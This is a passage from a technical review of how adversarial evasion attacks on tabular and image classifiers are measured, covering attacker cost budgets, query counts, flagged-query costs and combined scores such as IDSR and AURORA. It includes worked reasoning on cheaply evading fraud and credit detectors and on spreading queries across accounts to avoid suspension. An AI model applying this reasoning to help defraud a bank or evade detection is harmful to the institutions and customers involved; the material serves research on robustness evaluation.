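Kireev and colleagues treat the search as finding a path through a graph. Each feasible row is a node, and an edge connects two rows that differ in one feature. The edge's length is the cost of that change. For numerical features, the search considers only a grid of values, so it can miss a cheaper change to a value between grid points.

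Their main algorithm, Universal Greedy, repeatedly makes the change that gains the most model confidence per dollar. Suppose the detector gives a payment a 30% chance of being legitimate and accepts anything above 50%:

| First change | Chance rises to | Cost | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 38% | $0.10 | 80 points |
| Email domain | 42% | $0.20 | 60 points |
| Card type | 55% | $20.00 | 1.25 points |

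The algorithm changes the device first. If changing the email domain then raises the chance to 51%, it stops, and the attacker has spent $0.30. But if both changes together reach only 48%, the attacker also has to buy the card, which would have been enough alone, and spends $20.30 instead of $20.

On the payment data, a slower search that always finds the cheapest adversarial example gave a minimum cost to compare with Universal Greedy's. Universal Greedy's median example cost no more than the minimum and its examples cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum. Universal Greedy needs only the model's scores, so it also works on decision trees. Against the TabNet network, it succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices.

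### Prices, gains and results

The experiments used three public datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Price of some changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot, over 3,400 accounts | Find bots | Likes per tweet $0.025, number of replies $2 | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS, about 600,000 payments | Find fraud | Device $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | Payment amount |
| HomeCredit, about 300,000 applicants | Predict default | Hour of application $0.10, phone $10, car ownership $100, education $1,000 | Loan amount |

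Some prices came from darknet markets, and others were assumptions. In the extended version of the paper, Kireev and colleagues assume that an applicant can pay $10,000 to share the credit of someone with a perfect score of 1, which halves the gap between the applicant's score and 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, which no norm on the raw values would reproduce.

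The estimates of gain are rougher than the estimates of cost. Subtracting dollars from followers treats each follower as worth $1. On that assumption, attacks on TwitterBot succeeded for 80% of accounts with a budget of $1,000, but for only 22% when the gain had to cover the cost. For HomeCredit, the gain is the whole loan, which is accurate for a fraudster who will never repay but too high for someone who will.

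On the payment data, attacks succeeded on 45.3% of correctly classified payments with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with $30, averaged over three models. An attacker with $10 can't afford a new card type, and the other changes cost at most 30 cents in total, so about four-fifths of the successes at $30 were possible for 30 cents or less. The result at $10 is fairly insensitive to the prices of a new device and email domain, because the attacker could still afford both if they cost 30 times as much.

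The success rate rises to 68.2% with no budget limit, which is odd because changing all three features costs only $20.30. Wider versions of the search reached about 56% without a limit, so something other than money must explain the extra successes.

Attackers could turn nearly every payment into a successful adversarial example against TabNet, with an average profit of $125. Success rates were at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, but that model was only 62% accurate.

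### Training against each kind of attacker

Kireev and colleagues then trained TabNet on adversarial examples from each kind of attacker. As a baseline, they also trained a model with every changeable feature set to zero, which leaves the attacker nothing to edit. On TwitterBot, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so they saw no need for a more complicated defence there. Accuracy fell further on the payment data (75.5% to 68.5%) and on the loans (68.0% to 55.6%).

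Training against a cost-bounded attacker worked against the same kind of attacker, as long as its budget was no larger than the one used in training. On the payment data, it also helped against utility-bounded attackers. But training with a $30 budget reduced accuracy to 66%, which is worse than ignoring the changeable features.

Part of the lost accuracy may come from training with a form of PGD that can make fractional changes, chosen because training needs many examples quickly. When a card costs $20, a $3 budget buys 15% of a switch, turning (1, 0) into (0.85, 0.15). Accuracy fell from 73% to 69% as the training budget rose from $1 to $10, although a real attacker could afford the same edits with either amount.

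On the loan data, training against a cost-bounded attacker did little to stop utility-bounded ones. With a training budget of $4,000, the attacker's average utility rose in some tests. Kireev and colleagues conclude that this training is ineffective when the attacker has a different objective, because it protects a small loan as heavily as a large one. Training against utility-bounded attackers protects large loans more heavily. With τ at $1 million, it cut the attack success rate by 40% and left accuracy at 68%. It also improved robustness to cost-bounded attackers, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective.

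However, they average utility over successful attacks only, which creates the same selection effect as with perturbation size. Suppose ten attacks earn $100,000 each and ten earn $900,000 each, an average of $500,000. A defence that stops only the $100,000 attacks raises the average to $900,000, although the total falls from $10 million to $9 million. Multiplying average utility by the success rate gives the profit per attacked row, which allows a fairer comparison.

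The main experiments also assume that the attacker can't change the gain. In the extended version, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the payment amount, at a cost of $1 for every dollar added. Both kinds of training still helped, but stricter utility-bounded training no longer gave consistently better protection. The test was also mild, because raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 adds $1,800 to both the gain and the cost, so the attacker has no reason to do it for profit.

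### Guessed prices and measured ones

Kireev and colleagues name the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains as the main limitation of their work. They answer the objection that the prices are largely guesses by arguing that choosing ε for a norm also takes a guess, and that the defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attack at a low price also resists it at a higher one.

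A limit lower than the one assumed can also hurt honest people. Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better decision. Suppose applicants repay their loans only if their true score is at least 50, and everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. A lender who requires 60 makes no mistakes. If people can raise their scores by only 5 points, the same rule refuses good applicants with true scores from 50 to 54. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that any error in the assumed costs of changing features can make an otherwise perfect classifier no better than random guessing. This worst-case result does not predict how a classifier will do on ordinary loan data. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) suggests training for the worst costs within a plausible set, which someone still has to choose.

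Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object in *CaFA* that pricing every feature by hand doesn't carry over from one field to another. Their attack calculates a cost automatically from the number of features changed and the largest change after standardising the columns. This is easier to apply, but it returns to measuring distance. It would again favour the $20 card over the 30-cent pair, because it counts changed features without using prices. Researchers in strategic classification also usually model cost as a distance, the Mahalanobis distance, according to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026).

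*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured such costs in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, whose phones carried an app modelled on those that lenders use to score borrowers. In randomly chosen weeks, the app offered people money to change one behaviour, such as three shillings for each text sent. A bonus of one US cent per action produced about 24.5 extra texts a week, but only 0.5 extra people called during working hours. The researchers used these responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour, then built decision rules that relied less on behaviours that were easy to change. When people learned how a rule worked, performance fell by about 23% for standard rules and 8% for the new ones.

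Unlike the fixed prices for devices and cards, these costs grow with the square of the change, so sending twice as many extra texts costs four times as much. The estimates of how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another were too noisy to use, so this model also adds up separate costs. Data from volunteers who send extra texts is of little use for estimating the price of a forged document or a stolen card.

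### Different attackers, different years

A single set of costs also ignores differences between people. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone at the 10th. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that guarantees proved for one shared cost don't carry over to groups with different costs. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) study people whose abilities differ and are unknown to the defender. They prove that, for some kinds of manipulation, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules the defender is choosing between, even if the defender sees each person's features before and after the change. Setting the costs to match the most capable attacker avoids underestimating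 the threat, but makes the model stricter than necessary for everyone else.

Prices also change, sometimes because of the classifier itself. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) models them as the result of supply and demand: if a classifier rewards a feature, people will pay for help changing it, and sellers will set their prices accordingly. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of universities that stopped requiring admission tests. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

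Alhanouti and colleagues model a university that chooses this year's admission rule knowing that it will affect next year's costs, but not exactly how. In experiments based partly on real admissions data, planning for this effect made decisions slightly worse in the first year but reduced the total loss over both years. The university could also make gaming harder by steering future costs. However, Alhanouti and colleagues chose the formula linking decisions to costs instead of estimating it from past price changes. A bank that relied on the $20 card price would need to keep checking it, especially after changing how much weight its model gives to card type.

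### Cheap rows that get caught

An adversarial row may be cheap to produce but still look wrong. Kireev and colleagues treat the changeable features as independent, but some of the loan features are clearly related. One seems to record whether an applicant lives outside their registered region, and another whether they live outside their registered city. For $100, an attacker could change only the first and produce an applicant who lives outside their registered region but inside their registered city.

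Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection from the gain, though they don't test this. If p is the chance of being caught and L is the extra loss when that happens, the expected utility is

(1 − p) · g − c − p · L.

If the bank catches 95% of payments like the $200 one with the 30-cent edit, the attacker still expects to make 0.05 × 200 − 0.30 = $9.70 on each. If every failure also costs the attacker a $20 card, the attacker instead expects to lose $9.30 on each. The chance of being caught depends on the bank's checks, so a cost-based measure still needs an estimate of how suspicious the row looks.

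## Query counts and what they cost

Each failed attempt takes the attacker time and sometimes money, and it gives the system's operator, such as a bank, another chance to notice the attack. Papers usually measure this effort by counting queries, whether the attacker sends them singly or in batches. A transfer attack needs only one query, to submit the finished example. A query-based attack may need hundreds of thousands, and the number varies from input to input, so papers report a mean or a median.

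### Averages that leave out the failures

When an attack fails, nobody knows how many queries it would have needed, only how many it made before giving up. Many averages therefore cover only the successes. Suppose an attack would eventually succeed on all of 100 rows. It needs 100 queries for each of 40 rows, 1,000 for each of 30, 10,000 for each of 20, and 100,000 for each of the last 10. The results depend on the query limit:

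| Limit per row | Success rate | Mean, successes only | Median, successes only | Mean spent, all rows | Median needed, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 100 | 100 | 340 | over 500 |
| 5,000 | 70% | 486 | 100 | 1,840 | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 2,600 | 1,000 | 7,340 | 1,000 |
| None | 100% | 12,340 | 1,000 | 12,340 | 1,000 |

The attack is the same in every line, but the mean query count over successes ranges from 100 to 12,340 because of the selection effect that also distorts average perturbation sizes. Counting each failure as if it used the full query limit raises the mean, but still understates the 12,340 queries the attack needs on average.

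As with perturbation size, the median over all rows is more stable but doesn't reflect the hardest rows. A reader who sees a median of 1,000 might estimate that 100 rows take 100,000 queries, when they take 1,234,000.

An attacker who doesn't care which rows succeed would divide total queries by successes. With a limit of 500, that gives 34,000 / 40 = 850 queries per success, compared with 12,340 with no limit. Giving up early therefore suits this attacker, but not a defender who wants to find every weak row.

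### Success against queries

A curve of the success rate against the number of queries shows the results for every limit at once. Let S(q) be the share of inputs on which the attack has succeeded within q queries. An input uses another query only if the attack hasn't succeeded yet, so the mean number spent with a limit of Q is

mean spent = [1 − S(0)] + [1 − S(1)] + … + [1 − S(Q − 1)].

This is the area above the curve. The area below it, as a share of the whole rectangle, is

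area under the curve = 1 − mean spent / Q.

For the example above, the area is 32% with a query limit of 500, 63% with 5,000 and 85% with 50,000, so areas from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same limit.

The area under the curve also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose attack X succeeds on 60% of inputs after 100 queries and on no more after that, while attack Y succeeds on none until 1,000 queries and then on 90%. On a linear axis up to 10,000 queries, X has an area of 59% and Y has 81%. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 queries, where each tenfold increase has the same width, X has 30% and Y has 22.5%. The choice of axis reverses the ranking by area, but the curves still show which attack succeeds more often at a given query limit.

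In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and plotted such curves for several of them. Against one classifier, the Square attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which adds random noise before the model has given any feedback. Images this easy lower the average query count for almost any attack.

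The success rate for a given number of queries also depends on what the model returns. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, Suya and colleagues report a best success rate of 20% with 10,000 queries when the attacker sees only the predicted label, and nearly 100% when the attacker sees the scores for every class.

### When an attack stops

For attacks that start from the original input and stop at the first wrong answer, the query count measures how hard it was to fool the model. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump start from an input that the model already gets wrong and spend most of their queries moving it closer to the original, so their count mostly measures how long they kept improving the example.

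A query count means little without the distance the attack had reached by then. Suppose an attack's adversarial example is at a distance of 2.0 from the original after 500 queries, 0.6 after 5,000 and 0.5 after 50,000. The example fools the model at all three points, so a paper could report 100% success with any of those counts.

Attacks can be compared more fairly by counting the queries each needs to reach a target distance. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, did this on ImageNet photographs. To reach a median L2 distance of 10, the boundary attack needed a median of 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump needed 1,752.

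### Counts and success rates on three tables

Itzhakev and colleagues found the opposite order on the Hate data in the study that also tested feature coherence. These are the ranges over the four attacked models:

| | Hate | ICU | VideoTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, mean queries | 275–310 | 902–3,532 | 57,628–60,173 |
| HopSkipJump, mean queries | 120,243–120,361 | 119,231–121,633 | 16,311–118,374 |
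| Transfer, queries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary, success rate | 100% | 98.6–99.9% | 65.9–82.6% |
| HopSkipJump, success rate | 100% | 97.9–99.2% | 50.0–67.9% |
| Transfer, success rate | 2.7–85.7% | 8.2–48.9% | 49.5–50.6% |

On Hate, HopSkipJump made about 400 times as many queries as the boundary attack for the same success rate. The settings explain most of this. HopSkipJump ran for up to 50 iterations on Hate and ICU. In the standard version, the batch of random variations it submits grows with the square root of the iteration number, and here it started at 500. That gives

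500 × (√1 + √2 + … + √50) ≈ 119,500 queries.

All eight averages on Hate and ICU are within 2% of this figure. So 120,000 is roughly the number of queries the settings prescribed, and HopSkipJump might have produced a usable example much earlier. By the same rule, the 1,000-iteration limit on VideoTQ would allow about 8.7 million queries. The averages there are far lower, so something else must have ended those runs.

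The boundary attack could run for up to 3,000 iterations, with the number of trials set to 20. The product, 60,000, is close to the attack's query counts on VideoTQ, so it probably ran to the limit there. On Hate, it stopped far below that limit.

The attack's step settings may explain why it stopped early on Hate and left about 103 features changed. One setting, epsilon, normally controls how much of the remaining distance to the original the attack tries to cover in each step. The study set it to one, which would put the example back on the original row, where the model gives the right answer and the step fails. After a failure, the software normally multiplies the step by an adaptation factor to make it smaller, but the study set that factor to one as well, so the step would not shrink. These settings don't explain the long runs on VideoTQ, and the researchers had adapted the attack for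 tables, so their code may use the settings differently.

The failures on VideoTQ make its average query counts harder to interpret. HopSkipJump succeeded on half the rows against the random forest, with an average of 108,680 queries. If that average covers only successes and each failure took as many queries, the attack used about 217,000 queries per success.

### What one query buys

In the transfer attacks on Hate, success on the surrogate poorly predicted success on the attacked models. The attacks fooled the surrogate on 98.9% of rows whether they changed random columns or important ones. They fooled the attacked models on 2.7–13.7% of rows when they changed random columns and 20.3–85.7% when they changed important ones.

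Even the weakest transfer attack, with a success rate of 2.7%, needs only about 37 queries per success (1 / 0.027), compared with about 300 for the boundary attack. But those 37 queries cover 37 different rows, and an applicant who needs one particular loan can't substitute someone else's application.

On VideoTQ, all five transfer attacks succeeded against the random forest on exactly 50.0% of rows. The attacked rows were split evenly between the two classes, so the attacks could have fooled the model on every row of one class and none of the other. Success rates for each class would show whether they did.

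The gap between one query and 120,000 also applies only to attacks that use labels alone. Itzhakev and colleagues assumed that the attacker would see the model's confidence score after every query, but neither query-based attack used that score. An attack that did might have needed far fewer queries.

### The time per example

Itzhakev and colleagues report an average of 518.4 seconds per example for the query-based attacks and about 243.6 seconds for the transfer attacks. But about 240.5 of the 243.6 seconds went into training the surrogate and a model of feature importance, which the attacker only has to do once. Producing the example took 0.08 seconds, and querying the attacked model took about three. For larger numbers of examples, the difference is much greater:

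| Examples | Query-based attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 100 | 14.4 hours | 9.1 minutes |
| 1,000 | 144 hours | 55 minutes |

These totals include failed attempts. At the lowest success rate on Hate, 1,000 successes would take about 37,000 attempts and 32 hours, still much less than 144 hours.

The three seconds can't be the usual time for a query. At that speed, even the smallest average in the results for the query-based attacks, 275 queries, would take 825 seconds, which is longer than the 518 seconds. The three seconds may include a one-off step such as loading the model, in which case 1,000 transfer examples would take only about five minutes.

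The paper's formula for the time of a query-based attack is also wrong as printed:

time = n · t² · α · β.

Here n is the number of queries, α is the time to query the model, β is the time for one optimisation step, and t is the time for a single query, which seems to be the same thing as α. The formula multiplies four times together, so the result is in seconds to the fourth power. The formula for transfer attacks adds a similar product to the training time in ordinary seconds, which makes no sense. If each query goes with one optimisation step, a consistent version would be

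time = n · (α + β).

With 120,000 queries, α = 0.004 seconds and β = 0.001 seconds, the total is 600 seconds. The published formula gives 0.0000077 if the times are in seconds and 7.7 million if they are in milliseconds. The reported timings appear to be measurements, so the error in the formula doesn't affect them.

Preparing a transfer attack takes time and data to train the surrogate. The study used 3,320 rows for Hate, 62,848 for ICU and 33,727 for VideoTQ. An attacker who had the rows but not their labels could get the labels by querying the attacked model. On Hate, that would take up to 3,320 queries, or about 18 for each of the 182 attacked rows. Itzhakev and colleagues first say that transfer attacks need more computing resources than query-based ones, then conclude that they need fewer. Their timings support that conclusion only for computing time.

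### The price of a query

Older papers cite a price of $1.50 per 1,000 images for Google's Cloud Vision. An O'Reilly book uses this price to calculate a monthly bill for 4,300 requests. The first 1,000 are free and the other 3,300 round up to 4,000, so the bill is $6. Google Cloud has since stopped rounding up to the next 1,000. It also charges for each type of analysis separately, so detecting faces and labels in the same picture counts twice.

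In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* listed $4.50 per 1,000 predictions after the first 1,000 each month, and $1.80 per 1,000 above five million. Product Search is a different service from label detection, so its $4.50 rate doesn't mean that the old label detection price has tripled. Amazon's image service, Rekognition, charged $1 per 1,000 images for the first million each month until November 2021, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021).

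HopSkipJump's 120,000 queries would cost about $180 at $1.50 per 1,000 and about $535 at $4.50. The boundary attack's 300 queries would fit within Google's free allowance. These prices are for public image services, but a bank doesn't sell access to its fraud detector. An attacker may have to attempt a real payment to test it, which could get the card blocked.

For some attackers, queries cost almost nothing. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware with encrypted weights. Defenders can also query their own models as often as they like. In both cases, computing time is more informative than the number of queries.

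### Attackers with unequal resources

Comparing query counts can be unfair if one attacker starts with more help than another. The ODS-RGF attack uses several surrogate models to choose its queries, but its designers compared it with the Square attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same surrogates. Their version first submits an example built on the surrogates and runs the ordinary Square attack only if that example fails.

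| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square, without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square, with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. It averaged 117 queries, but probably few individual images needed close to that number. If the images that needed the Square attack took the usual 2,317 queries, the first query succeeded for about 95% of images, and the median would be one.

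Suya and colleagues also object to comparing attacks after a fixed number of iterations, because an iteration takes much longer in some attacks than in others. This matters most for transfer attacks, which all use one query. They tested 11 transfer attacks that extend BIM, first for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM for the same number of iterations, but MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast and did better for the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% after the usual 40 iterations to nearly 80% in a longer run.

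The test used only 100 images, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Small differences between attacks could therefore be due to chance, but a rise from 20% to 80% is too large for that.

Running an attack for more iterations doesn't always raise its success rate. Against a model trained to resist attacks, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten iterations, although its loss on the surrogates kept improving. Its success rate on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the attacked model was still low, so results on the surrogates couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Reporting the best success rate over all iterations therefore assumes knowledge that an attacker with one query wouldn't have. Testing the example after each of 100 iterations would take 100 queries.

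Ranking query-based attacks by running time instead of query count can also reverse their order. In a label-only test, Suya and colleagues compared BayesOpt, which does a lot of computation to choose each query, with RayS, which does very little. BayesOpt succeeded more often given the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded much more often given the same running time. When the attacks had access to all the model's scores, Square beat a version of BayesOpt on both measures. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting running time as well as query counts.

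They also recommend harder tests, such as smaller perturbation budgets and models trained to resist attacks. When almost every attack succeeds, success rates can't be used to tell good attacks from mediocre ones. Against one resistant model, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

### Counting flagged queries separately

A total query count treats a photograph that a website accepts the same as one that it blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that blocked content costs the attacker more, because it can lead to a suspended account. They call a query flagged if the model assigns it to a class that the system is meant to filter out. This depends only on the model's output, so a harmless picture that the model blocks counts as flagged, and a successful adversarial example doesn't. The cost of an attack is then

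cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Since these costs vary from one system to another, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can insert their own.

They measured both on ImageNet, treating the image's original class as the one the system flags. These are the median numbers of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10:

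| Attack | Flagged share | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

The attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries, but the gaps differ. The boundary attack made less than half as many queries as OPT, but more than three-quarters as many flagged queries. The median total and the median flagged count may come from different images, so putting them into the formula gives only a rough cost. Calculating the cost for each image and then taking the median would avoid this.

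The measure also assumes that one class is bad and that the attacker wants to leave it. This was true of only half the rows that Itzhakev and colleagues attacked in the Hate data. The other half were ordinary users whom the attack made look hateful, so a successful example would be flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues often simplify the formula by setting c₀ to zero, which leaves only the flagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that ordinary queries can add up to a larger cost. They set the cost of an unflagged query to 1 and that of a flagged one to c*:

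total cost = N_flagged · c* + N_unflagged.

This is the earlier formula in different units, with c* = 1 + c_flagged / c₀. An ordinary query count is the case c* = 1, and a count of only flagged queries is the limit as c* goes to infinity.

Salmani and colleagues illustrate the problem with the social network X by counting the accounts an attacker would need. They assume that an account is lost after ten flagged posts and can make 2,400 posts a day, so one flagged post uses as much of an account as 240 unflagged ones. Some attacks designed to limit flagged queries make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged. The flagged queries would then take ten accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. The comparison depends on how fast the attacker works, because an account that reaches its daily limit can be used again the next day.

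Both formulas weight every flagged query equally, but a security team may ignore the first and investigate after several. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. If each query independently had a 1% chance of prompting an investigation, the chance of at least one investigation after 300 queries would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

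## Combined scores and where the measures disagree

By now an attack on a table can have a success rate, several distances, a share of valid rows, an anomaly rate, a price and a query count, and it will rarely come first on all of them. Most papers report only a few. In their review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues list eight practical concerns and count how many studies took each one into account:

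| Concern | What it asks | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How often does the model get the answer wrong? | 53 |
| Feasibility | Does the row obey the data's rules? | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Do the data suit the attack being studied? | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency | How much time, memory and how many queries does it take? | 18 |
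| Transferability | Do the examples also fool other models? | 15 |
| Plausibility | Would the row look realistic to an expert? | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | Is the original label still correct? | 6 |

The counts include studies that built a concern into the attack's design without measuring it. For example, a study whose attack rounds ages to whole numbers counts under feasibility even if nobody checked how many of the attack's rows were valid. The average study covered 3.7 of the eight concerns, two studies covered seven, and none covered all eight.

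Studies with the same concern don't always use the same measure. For efficacy, most report a success rate or robust accuracy, but six divide the model's accuracy on adversarial rows by its accuracy on the originals. They call this ratio the "evasion increase rate", although by the review's formula, a stronger attack lowers it. One study of credit scoring measured the money the bank lost. For efficiency, the most common measure is running time, but some studies count queries instead.

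Dyrmishi and colleagues also find no agreement on how the concerns relate to each other. For instance, it's unclear whether feasibility is part of plausibility or a separate requirement. This matters for combined scores, because adding two overlapping measures counts the same flaw twice.

### Successes that don't look like outliers

One way to combine two measures is to count only the successes that also pass a second test. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, do this with an outlier test. They call the result the in-distribution success rate (IDSR):

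IDSR = success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

They propose it alongside a new attack based on a variational autoencoder (VAE). Training a VAE pushes its compressed rows, called latent codes, towards a normal distribution, so a small step from one code should usually lead to another realistic row. The attack finds that step with C&W's method, minimising ‖δ‖² plus a penalty with weight λ, where δ is the change to the code. The decoder half of the network then turns the new code into the altered row.

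The formula for IDSR may be flawed. As printed, it multiplies the success rate by the share of rows that aren't outliers, with both measured over all attacked rows. The product equals the share of rows that succeed and aren't outliers only if success and outlier status are independent. Suppose 50 of 100 altered rows fool the model and 50 are outliers. The product is 25%, but the true share is zero if the outliers are the successes, and 50% if they are the failures.

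The published figures seem to avoid this problem. On the Adult census data, the VAE attack fooled a plain neural network on 51.0% of 500 rows (255 rows) and had an IDSR of 42.6% (213 rows). The other 42 successful rows are 16.5% of the 255, which matches the published outlier rate, whereas 16.5% of 500 would be 82.5 rows. Every IDSR on the four datasets with 500 attacked rows also gives a whole number of rows. So the outlier rate probably covers only successful examples, which makes IDSR the share of attacked rows that pass both tests.

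These are the results against the plain neural network, for PGD applied directly to the rows and for the VAE attack:

| Dataset | PGD, success | PGD, IDSR | VAE attack, success | VAE attack, IDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Phishing (web addresses) | 96.8% | 0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| German (credit) | 89.5% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Electricity (prices) | 62.6% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
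| PenDigits (handwriting) | 85.4% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Covertype (forests) | 95.0% | 0% | 88.7% | 56.7% |

On Adult and Covertype, PGD has a higher success rate than the VAE attack but a lower IDSR. On German, the VAE attack does badly by both measures. That dataset has only 1,000 rows, too few to train the VAE well, and the decoder restored only 74% of the categories correctly.

He et al. also tested two other attacks that use the same VAE, and report that their own always had the best or second-best IDSR of the three. One of the others, DeltaZ, works only with two classes, so only two attacks were compared on PenDigits and Covertype, where second place was also last place.

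### An outlier test in the attack's own space

The outlier test measures the Mahalanobis distance between an example's latent code and the average code of the training rows. This favors the VAE attack, which keeps changes to the latent code small, over PGD, which changes the row without regard to the code. A separate detector trained on the rows themselves would be fairer.

The test also doesn't detect decoder errors. German has 11 categorical features, so a decoder that gets 26% of categories wrong changes about three of them per row even when δ is zero. The latent code is then the same as the original row's, so its distance doesn't reflect these errors.

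The paper's formula also applies its cutoff to the wrong quantity. For a code of 16 numbers, the chi-squared value at the 95% level is 26.3, which applies to the squared distance, but the formula compares it with the unsquared distance. The cutoff should then be √26.3, or 5.1. If the software makes the same mistake, its cutoff is about five times too high, and the test would almost never flag an ordinary row. PGD's outlier rate of zero on Electricity would then be weak evidence that its rows look normal. The paper doesn't give the outlier rate of unaltered rows, which would settle the question.

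IDSR also depends on the attack's settings. He and colleagues chose PGD's budget of 0.5 with a grid search, but don't say whether they searched for the highest success rate or the highest IDSR. A smaller budget would probably lower PGD's success rate on Phishing, but its IDSR there is already zero and can't fall further. The VAE attack has a similar trade-off. In one test on Adult, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased its success rate from 52% to 67% and the change to the code from 0.45 to 0.85.

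Two attacks can have similar IDSRs for different reasons. On Adult, DeltaZ had an IDSR of 50.0% against the plain network, compared with 42.6% for the VAE attack. DeltaZ succeeded more often, on 367 rows compared with 255, but the test flagged 117 of its successes and only 42 of the VAE attack's. An attacker who loses an account with every flagged row might prefer the VAE attack despite its lower IDSR.

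### AURORA's distance, threshold and discount

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a tool that combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100 for the model. AURORA runs several attacks and discounts results from attacks that move rows too far.

The distance has two parts. For numerical features, it is the Euclidean distance after scaling. For categorical features, it is the Hamming distance, the number of one-hot columns that differ, so one change of category counts as 2. The threshold for an acceptable distance is

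T = 2C + Σ |median of numerical feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features. If the distance exceeds T, AURORA adds a penalty of C × T/10 for each invalid case, such as a categorical feature with two active columns or none.

Now let x be the amount by which the distance exceeds T, or zero if it doesn't. AURORA multiplies the attack's result by

- 1 if x = 0,
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is above 0 and at most T,
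- T / (20x − 10T) if x is larger than T.

The last line is a simpler form of the published expression. The multiplier falls in a straight line from 1 at the threshold to 0.1 at twice the threshold, then shrinks towards zero without reaching it:

| Distance | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Up to T | 1 |
| 1.5T | 0.55 |
| 2T | 0.10 |
| 3T | 0.033 |
| 10T | 0.006 |

Silva and colleagues tested AURORA on a model that detects attacks on a computer network. They used CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, with two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the state of the connection. HopSkipJump, run without any rules for tables, changed the model's prediction on 81.8% of 1,000 rows. But its distance was 147.22, and the threshold was 4.03. That gives

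x = 147.22 − 4.03 = 143.19,

multiplier = 4.03 / (20 × 143.19 − 10 × 4.03) = 0.00143,

adjusted rate = 81.8% × 0.00143 = 0.12%.

The discount is reasonable here because the attack put values as high as 247,739 in columns that may contain only 0 or 1. A rule filter would have rejected such rows outright, but Silva and colleagues chose a formula that keeps a small part of every result, so a non-zero rate never becomes zero.

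### Changing every category for free

The threshold is much too lenient on categorical changes. It allows 2 for each categorical feature, and a change of category counts as 2, so changing categories alone never triggers a discount in any table. In this experiment, which has two categorical features, the threshold is 4 plus the medians of the numerical features, which add only about 0.03. Changing both categories counts as exactly 4.

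The version of HopSkipJump that restored valid categories after the attack had a distance of 4.0, which suggests that its typical example changed both the protocol and the connection state. AURORA did not adjust its rate of 42.9%. In a loan table, an attack could change an applicant's employment, education and marital status and still receive full credit.

The two parts of the distance also share one allowance, so an attack that changes only one of the two categories has about 2 left for the numerical features. If those features are scaled from 0 to 1 and the two parts are added together, two numerical features can move by at most √2, or about 1.41. Both could therefore go from one end of their range to the other without a discount.

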